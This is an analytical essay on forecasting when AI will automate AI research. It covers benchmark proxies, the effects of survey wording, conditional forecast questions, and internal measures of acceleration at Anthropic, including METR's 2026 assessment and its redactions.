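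By a rough calculation, correct starting scores would remove most of the overestimate for SWE-bench Verified and nearly half of the underestimate for Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified, going from 71.7% to 88% multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. The same improvement from 62% gives about 83%, close to the outcome of 80.9%. For Cybench, going from 35% to 62% multiplies the odds by 3.0, and the same improvement from 45% gives about 71%. The correction for SWE-bench Verified is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that every forecaster started from 71.7%, and some reasoned from 55%.

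Faulty problems could also have kept SWE-bench Verified below 88%, although Epoch AI's writer doubts that they capped scores at 80%. He finds the shortfall slightly puzzling, thinks it may be chance, and doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of it. Cybersecurity skill may have improved faster than anyone had reason to expect. The survey can't show that fame caused either error, because the two benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty and starting score.

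The survey shows that one prominent result can move forecasts a long way. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% until OpenAI reported 24% for o3. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points below the final score of 40.7% before this announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. Forecasters were right to respond, since o3's result was very informative about what models could do, but they seem to have responded slightly too much. The 24% may also have been too high, since it came from OpenAI's own evaluation and Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

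### A design that would separate relevance from attention

No published study seems to vary the relevance and the salience of tasks separately. The closest common practice is to publish some of a benchmark's tasks and keep the rest private. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* explains that if models do better on the public tasks, the difference measures the effect of training on them. This comparison can reveal leaked answers, but not whether forecasters expect too much of famous tasks. It also provides little evidence about relevance if all the tasks test the same skill.

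A better study would start with pairs of tasks matched for content. Half the pairs would closely resemble research work, such as finding out why a training run failed. The other half would be less relevant to research but similar in length and difficulty, such as solving logic puzzles. Researchers would check that existing models did equally well on both tasks in each pair, then publish one at random and keep the other private. The published tasks would need a leaderboard and probably a prize, since most new benchmarks never become famous.

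The researchers would then test new models on both sets for a year or two. They would also ask forecasters to predict the results before the public tasks became well known, and again afterwards. Each forecaster would see the same kind of past scores for both sets and would know which set was public.

Suppose, for example, that models start at 30% on both sets and finish at 75% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones. Publication would have added 15 points to the gain on the public tasks. If forecasters had predicted 80% and 50%, a 30-point difference, they would have overestimated the effect of attention by 15 points. Comparing the more relevant pairs with the less relevant ones would show whether developers' extra effort goes mainly into the tasks that resemble research.

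Randomly assigning tasks to be public or private would address the main weakness of the Cybench comparison, because both sets would cover the same subjects and start from the same scores. The study would need many tasks, though. With 200 in each set and four independent scores, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point effect would be about 13 points. Running models on the same tasks each time would reduce this margin somewhat.

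Keeping the private tasks private would be difficult. Testers usually send tasks to a company's servers, so they would need an agreement that the company won't store or train on them. Developers could also train for the private tasks by accident. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out that a laboratory might happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles a hidden benchmark. Training for the public tasks should also improve performance on the matching private tasks, so the difference between the two sets would understate the effect of attention.

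Keeping tasks private wouldn't remove the advantage that models have on automatically scored work, so the study would also need a third set of tasks, made up of private research tasks that experts grade blind. If scores on the private automatic tests rose much faster than the experts' grades, privacy alone wouldn't make those tests a good basis for forecasting when AI will automate R&D.

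## How the question put to forecasters changes their answer

Rewording the milestone in a survey can change forecasts by decades without any new evidence. Respondents can't easily picture machines doing everything, so they probably imagine something more specific, such as a robot surgeon, and estimate when that will arrive instead. If so, the wording affects which proxy each respondent uses, and nobody else can see which one it was.

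### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies expectations about AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to two similar questions. One was about the year when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about the year when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

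An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The table gives the year by which forecasters saw a 50% chance of each milestone in all four rounds of the survey.

| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
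| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines. The wording rules this out, but the mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment.

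The order of the questions may matter too. Before estimating when every occupation would be automated, respondents gave dates for four of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the questions about particular jobs for a random half of respondents.

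Respondents' most common answers for the last occupation to be automated were in computer and mathematical work, their own field. A researcher who holds this view expects AI research to be automated at about the same time as everything else. Most forecasts built on coding benchmarks place this much earlier.

The survey also covered parts of AI research, and the dates varied greatly between them. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. The even-chance date was 12 years away for replicating a machine-learning paper and 19 years away for researching and writing a good one. A forecaster who used one of these tasks as a proxy for the whole job could therefore choose a date in the late 2020s, the mid-2030s or the early 2040s, depending on the task.

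Even the format of the answer had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The others gave the probability that it would happen within 10 years, 20 years and, for the question about tasks, 40 years. The date for every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

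### What the newest survey adds

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what researchers think now. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the response rate was 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

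The two questions give very different dates but similar changes over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait until every task is automated fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for every occupation fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of just over a third. By the end of 2024, the waits were 18 and 74 years. In all three rounds, the wait for occupations was about four times as long as the wait for tasks. Either question would show that researchers had come to expect automation sooner, but neither gives a date that a planner could rely on.

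Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than those for broad milestones. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks already seemed less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But the contrast suggests that the change in dates for broad milestones partly reflected a general change of mood about AI rather than a new view of particular abilities.

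AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines forecasters' answers to two questions, one about automating all tasks and one about automating all occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. This range is less misleading than a single year, but some of its 55-year width comes from the difference in wording, and collecting more answers to the same two questions wouldn't reduce that part.

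### A conditional question

Surveys can also reveal how relevant forecasters think a proxy is. Forecasters give the probability of a milestone, then give it again on the assumption that AI systems first achieve the proxy result. The difference between the two answers shows how much that result matters to their forecast.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, published a pilot study in August 2025. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on other questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

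The measure of progress was effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The milestone required effective compute to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years (an invented figure), meeting the milestone would take tenfold growth every four months for two years.

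The participants then answered again, assuming that AI systems do better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Chance of threefold speed-up | Chance if AI is better at month-long projects | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Write *A* for the speed-up and *E* for success at month-long projects. Bayes' rule gives

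(odds of *A* given *E*) / (odds of *A*) = P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | not *A*).

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of *E* in a future with the speed-up divided by its probability in a future without it. A ratio of 1 means *E* is no evidence either way. For the superforecasters, the odds go from 0.08/0.92 = 0.087 to 0.18/0.82 = 0.220, so the ratio is about 2.5. They treat success at month-long projects as evidence for the speed-up, but still think the speed-up probably wouldn't happen. One possible reason is that researchers would still have to wait for results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

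### Why a small update is ambiguous

The experts' ratio of 1.03 could mean that they consider month-long projects irrelevant to the speed-up. It could also mean that they already expected AI to succeed at them. The probability of the speed-up has to satisfy

P(*A*) = P(*E*) × P(*A* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*A* | not *E*).

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a speed-up at 20% overall, and at 20.5% if AI succeeds at month-long projects. If the expert thinks success has a 50% chance, the chance of a speed-up if AI fails is 19.5%, so the result hardly affects the forecast. If the expert thinks success has a 95% chance, the chance of a speed-up if AI fails is 10.5%. Success would then barely change the forecast, but failure would nearly halve it. To distinguish these cases, the organiser also has to ask the expert how likely success is, or what the chance of a speed-up would be if AI failed.

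Two forecasters can make the same small update on a benchmark result for different reasons, one because they already expected it and the other because they doubt that the benchmark is relevant. For example, both groups thought they would learn little from scores above human performance on RE-Bench. METR explains that many participants already expected AI to get such scores by 2027, but one participant also doubted that the benchmark captures novelty and open-ended planning.

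The experts did respond strongly to a different condition: they thought the threefold speed-up would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Going from 20% to above 50% requires a likelihood ratio of more than 4, so the experts evidently saw a large difference between beating researchers at month-long projects and replacing them. A forecaster who expects research to be automated once AI can do month-long tasks is assuming that this difference is small. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical of the speed-up even if AI could replace researchers.

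METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. If AI succeeded, the gap between their medians would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but failure might widen it. If both groups gave success a 30% chance, failure would leave the experts' forecast at about 20% and lower the superforecasters' to about 4%.

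All these figures are rough because the pilot had only 18 participants, and METR presents it as suggestive evidence. Ratios calculated from medians can also obscure large changes. If three forecasters go from 2%, 20% and 30% to 10%, 20.5% and 60%, the median rises by only half a percentage point, although two of them have at least doubled their forecasts.

Like conditional answers, forecasts of other people's judgments are easy to misreport. The average expert on the Institute's larger panel expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. According to a reader's comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario and was later corrected. The two differ because a forecaster who was certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario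 would also be certain that most wouldn't.

### From good coding to automated research

Interviews can show which proxies researchers use when nobody suggests one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI gradually takes over programming, then works more independently, and finally does research. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

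One reason to expect this, according to a professor, is that much of AI research can be seen as a huge search through the decisions that affect a model, from its training settings to how it runs after training. An agent that can write the code, run the experiment and measure the result can keep searching. The same company researcher added that models must first be able to evaluate and rank their own answers. Once they can, the researcher argued, human time no longer limits progress.

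Fifteen of the researchers separated ideas from execution, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Epoch AI's interviewees made a similar distinction in 2024. Two of the fifteen thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already generate plenty. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Models tend to learn what is typical of their data, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise exceptional ideas in advance.

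Later tests give some support to both views. Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts on TasteVal, where models can see their scores, which fits the professor's argument. In the shadow evaluations, good engineering didn't prevent bad research decisions, which fits the view that ideas are the obstacle. The usefulness of coding skill as a proxy therefore depends on how much of a company's research can be scored quickly and reliably.

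We can't estimate from these interviews how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through recommendations and professional contacts. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while several academics expected major obstacles. Company researchers see new models earlier, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

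When asked what evidence to watch for, participants most often mentioned coding ability, and several referred to METR's time horizons. One named a 40-hour horizon, and a few imagined agents completing research projects of 40 hours or more by themselves. METR's November 2026 update suggests that these are different milestones, since agents that could do a week's worth of checkable work still did badly at tasks that need judgement.

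### Two definitions of general AI

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. In late July 2026, it listed a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900.

The four-year difference is far smaller than the one between tasks and occupations in AI Impacts' surveys. Metaculus resolves its questions by stated criteria, which leave forecasters less room to interpret a question differently. Different people also answered at different times, so the criteria may explain only part of the contrast. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on these definitions have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the definition includes robotics.

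Neither date is a forecast of when AI research will be automated. The stronger definition is too demanding because it includes robotics, and a system could do nearly all of an AI company's research without handling physical objects. A system with broad abilities but poor research judgement could meet the weaker definition. Automated research could therefore come before the stronger milestone or long after the weaker one.

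Looser definitions can produce disagreement about the present as well as the future. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% said that self-improving AI already exists, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The definition covered a system that contributes to creating a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Respondents who focused on "contributes" could point to the code that AI systems already write at AI companies, while those who focused on the lack of human help could reasonably say that no such system exists yet. The poll is small, but a larger one with the same wording would be just as ambiguous.

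### Choosing a milestone to ask about

Making a milestone more precise solves this problem but can create another, which Field and colleagues call the specification problem. Their participants were discussing "red lines", which are limits that should trigger a response from governments or developers. One forecasting researcher said a more concrete red line becomes more "decoupled" from the danger it is supposed to represent. The same is true of milestones. Everyone can agree on whether a model has scored 90% on a named benchmark, but the score may be poor evidence of the model's ability to do research.

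Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing slower forecasts: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first is easier to observe, but anyone using it has to specify the kind of project, because agents in Greenblatt's trials had arguably already met it on software that was easy to check. The second is closer to what forecasters care about, but the share automated depends on how someone divides research into tasks.

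A conditional question can help with the choice, because it allows an organiser to estimate how far a result would move a forecast on average. Success and failure contribute equally to this average, so

expected change = 2 × P(*E*) × |P(*A* | *E*) − P(*A*)|.

If a forecaster with the superforecasters' median answers gives AI a 30% chance of succeeding at month-long projects, the expected change in the forecast is 2 × 0.3 × 10 = 6 percentage points. If the same forecaster is 90% sure that AI will pass some benchmark, but passing it would raise the forecast only from 8% to 8.5%, the expected change is 0.9 points, so the month-long projects are the better choice. For a forecaster with the experts' median answers and the same 30%, the expected change from the month-long projects would be only 0.3 points, and a question about replacing researchers might be more useful.

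The organiser also needs a result that outsiders can see. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Some thought that releasing such models would help competitors too much, or that the models would earn more by doing research than by serving customers. If companies do keep these models internal, a question that depends on public releases could stay unresolved long after a company has automated its research.

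## Measures taken inside AI companies

If AI companies keep their best research models to themselves, they also hold the most direct evidence of how much research those models do. A company can record who did the work on its own projects, how long it took and whether anyone could use the result. These records cover actual research, so there is no need to ask whether a test task resembles it. But the company still has to choose what to count, and every choice so far leaves out something that could change the forecast.

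### Counting code

The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to count, but a high share doesn't show that AI has replaced human work. The share can get very high without people writing any less. At Anthropic, it passed 80% in May 2026. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the human-written part would still be 1.6 times the engineer's daily total in 2024, though the two figures may count code differently.

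Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

A simple model shows what such an argument depends on. Suppose research output is

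*C*^*s* × *O*^(1−*s*),

where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is everything else researchers do and *s* is the weight of code. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by 8^*s*. That is exactly 2 if the weight of code is a third, 2.8 if it is a half and 1.5 if it is a fifth. The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project instead needed a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code wouldn't finish a single extra project until people also did more of everything else.

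### Work that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, so the figure doesn't measure fully automated research. It is still closer to the target milestone than a count of AI-written code, because leading research involves making some of the decisions.

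Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a newer model rates Claude's part in a project more generously than an older one did, the share can rise with no change in the work. Having one model rate samples from both months would remove that problem, and people could rate some of the same projects to check whether the model is too generous overall. Counting projects can also overstate the labour saved. If Claude led 26 out of 100 projects, but those 26 would have taken only 5% of researchers' time, the company would have saved far less than a quarter of its labour.

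Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data in a post that the newsletter thezvi quotes. He expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the two published points fit very different dates. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the last tenth of the work possibly being much harder than the first.

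### What staff report

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic researchers' median estimate in February was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean of the estimates was four times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's most capable internal model put the factor at about 12 on average, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

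The meaning of "four times as productive" isn't obvious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes one strict reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI systems or with technical staff who, without any AI, could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

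People who answer such a poll probably have something looser in mind. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for ten extra charts, which arrive in an hour and would have taken ten hours by hand. That feels like a tenfold gain, but the hour was not well spent if the charts were worth only half an hour of the researcher's time, which is why nobody used to make them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in surveys this small. When Anthropic asked 18 researchers about Mythos Preview, each person made up more than 5% of the sample. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance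 of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

Staff's answers rose from 2 to 12 in eight months. That growth would still be informative if staff exaggerated by the same factor every time, but no estimate of Anthropic's overall progress has grown nearly that much.

### From faster coding to faster research

Part of that discrepancy is arithmetic. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by a factor of

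1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The law also applies to research projects, such as a hypothetical 100-day project with 40 days of coding, 20 days of deciding what to do and interpreting results, and 40 days of waiting for experiments.

| Change | Coding | Decisions | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
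| None | 40 days | 20 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1.0 |
| Coding 12 times faster | 3.3 days | 20 days | 40 days | 63.3 days | 1.6 |
| Coding instant | 0 days | 20 days | 40 days | 60 days | 1.7 |
| Coding 12 times faster, decisions twice as fast | 3.3 days | 10 days | 40 days | 53.3 days | 1.9 |
| The same, with a quarter less experimenting | 3.3 days | 10 days | 30 days | 43.3 days | 2.3 |

Once coding is 12 times faster, making it instant saves only three more days, while better judgement about which experiments to run saves ten days. A forecaster who extrapolated the coding speed-up would expect research to keep accelerating even though its acceleration had nearly stopped.

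The example is too pessimistic in one way, since a researcher can start another project while waiting, as long as there are spare chips to run the extra experiments. Under the same formula, a twelvefold gain for individuals would produce a twofold gain for the company if it applied to about 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and records of AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic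 gave it free use of its models.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and they still disagree among themselves.

METR derived this number mainly from the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from timing researchers. It compared the growth of these scores before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

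A ratio of two growth rates is sensitive to both. Suppose the index had been growing by 15 points a year and then grew by 28.5, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the newest model's score were three points too high, the ratio would really be 1.7. If 15 points was an unusually slow start and a more normal rate was 20, the ratio would be 1.4, with no change at all in how fast Anthropic is moving now. (These numbers are invented.)

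METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up with rivals.

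METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models that the public can't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article. Three of these models finished training between July and October. The newsletter thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. If so, forecasts that rely on public scores would have missed part of the acceleration.

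### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is easy to misread as 80% of the progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the acceleration equals the old pace, and additional help from AI accounts for 80% of that. Without this help, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so the help accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress.

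The guess rests partly on METR's confidence that training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, didn't start growing faster. It also rests on interviews and surveys, which METR finds consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting researchers, and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's part has grown since.

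Ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration leaves many other possible causes, such as more staff, more computing power for experiments and more spending on data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. METR had headcount data and may have accounted for some of these factors, but outsiders cannot tell how.

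If training compute kept growing at the old rate, the rest of research would have had to accelerate by more than the index did. Suppose half of the old progress came from compute and half from better algorithms and data, and that these contributions add up. For total progress to be 1.9 times as fast, progress from algorithms and data would have to be 2.8 times as fast. That would be a large effect for AI assistants to have, given the table above, and METR considered a large acceleration surprising before it saw the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Either AI already helps with much more than coding, or other inputs grew, or the index overstates the acceleration, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

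Much of the potentially decisive evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

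Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

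The secrecy had already affected one published figure. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher factor plausible but thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

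The public and private versions don't contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have come away with a quite different impression. The episode also shows a problem with using uplift as a threshold. An estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 can't show whether a company is above or below 2, so the date on which the company is judged to have crossed that threshold depends heavily on who does the analysis.

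### How long a task agents complete in real use

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at tasks assigned by the companies' own staff, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. In September, OpenAI published monthly results for January to July, and in November it published a longer series with a revised method. Google DeepMind's similar chart, released with Gemini 4 Argon, covered only one period.

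Naam bases his case against benchmark trends on these data. He finds that agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and by faulty tools. Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons gives task lengths 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

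Some of this gap probably comes from METR's use of testers who are new to the task. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 to 3.3. With a doubling every four months, a gap of 33 corresponds to a delay of 20 months, and a gap of 3.3 to a delay of seven. Someone who reads a date straight off the benchmark trend would miss either delay, though only the longer one would change most people's plans.

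Naam recognises that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings if it stays constant. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, but the only evidence for this is a few months of data from OpenAI. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't confirm or refute it.

OpenAI's other figures look less discouraging. Success on its two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. On METR's curve with *s* = 1, the horizon grows by the same factor, so it would have doubled about every 4.6 months, close to the benchmark trend. This could be consistent with Naam's reading if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, where failures may be due more to vague requests than to the agent's ability, or if much of the improvement came before June.

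Measures of real use also have a selection problem that benchmarks don't, because people choose which tasks to delegate to AI. Here is an invented case with 100 two-hour tasks each month.

| Month | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 80 | 60% | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| October | 40 | 80% | 60 | 25% | 47% |

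The agents got better at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate fell because staff had begun to trust them with harder work. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this bias, since two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The overall rate can also overstate the agents' improvement if staff learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them.

### Whether the two findings conflict

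METR's finding that a company's progress has doubled, mostly thanks to AI, and Naam's finding that agents can't be trusted with half an hour's work can both be true. Suppose a researcher has eight hours of work that splits into 30 pieces of 16 minutes, and an agent gets 80% of them right. Explaining and checking each piece takes the researcher five minutes, or 150 minutes in all. Redoing the six failures takes another 96 minutes. The day's work then takes 246 minutes instead of 480, which is almost twice as fast.

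An agent with a 15-minute horizon could therefore double the speed of work that divides neatly, provided that checking is quick. If checking took 12 minutes per piece instead of five, the researcher would need 456 minutes and save almost nothing. This is one reason the same model might greatly speed up one team and barely help another. Because the researcher in this example still handles every piece, a large speed-up today is weak evidence that agents will soon manage without the researcher.

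METR and Naam also measured different things at different companies. METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks, and METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration partly because the index focuses on checkable work. Naam argues that such tasks don't represent research, so he could accept all of METR's numbers and still hold that real research ability is growing slowly.

Anthropic's index and OpenAI's real-use data do support conflicting inferences for forecasters. Todd used the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If five points on the index still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, an increase in index growth from 15 to 28.5 points a year should cut a company's doubling time from four months to about two. OpenAI's real-use data show no similar acceleration. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so there is still no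 direct comparison of the index with success on real tasks at the same company over the same months.

The forecast depends a great deal on whether faster progress on the index also makes agents better at research. If it does, those agents could speed up further progress. If it mostly makes them better at tasks with clear answers, the benefit to research will shrink as other work becomes the limit. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

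### What companies would have to publish

Companies own almost all of these data, so better forecasts depend on what they choose or are forced to release. In its May review, METR asked Anthropic for larger staff surveys with finer-grained answers, and for other evidence that would show changes earlier. Naam wants companies to compete on transparency and considers OpenAI the current standard. The newsletter thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

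Companies could share some useful figures while revealing little about how they train their models. Their researchers could log how they divide their week between coding, decisions and waiting for experiments, which would supply the fractions used in Amdahl's law. Companies could report how many minutes of human help each finished task took, because full automation requires that number to reach zero. They could also keep a few hundred past internal tasks and run every new model on them. The mix of tasks would then stay the same even if staff began delegating harder work, but the company would have to keep the tasks and their solutions out of its training data.

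An outside evaluator would still have to check the figures, since companies have reasons to understate their progress to regulators and overstate it to investors. Evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. METR also says that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

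Publishing after a delay might answer part of McCandlish's objection, because a rival would gain less from old figures. But old figures would also be less useful to forecasters. If horizons double every four months, a figure that is six months old understates the current one by a factor of 2.8.

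## One milestone forecast from several proxies

Companies publish little, and often late, so forecasters usually have to combine several imperfect proxies. The AI Futures Project is a good group to follow because it has forecast nearly the same milestone from task length, a benchmark, coding uplift and revenue, and it publishes its assumptions.

### Two methods for one date

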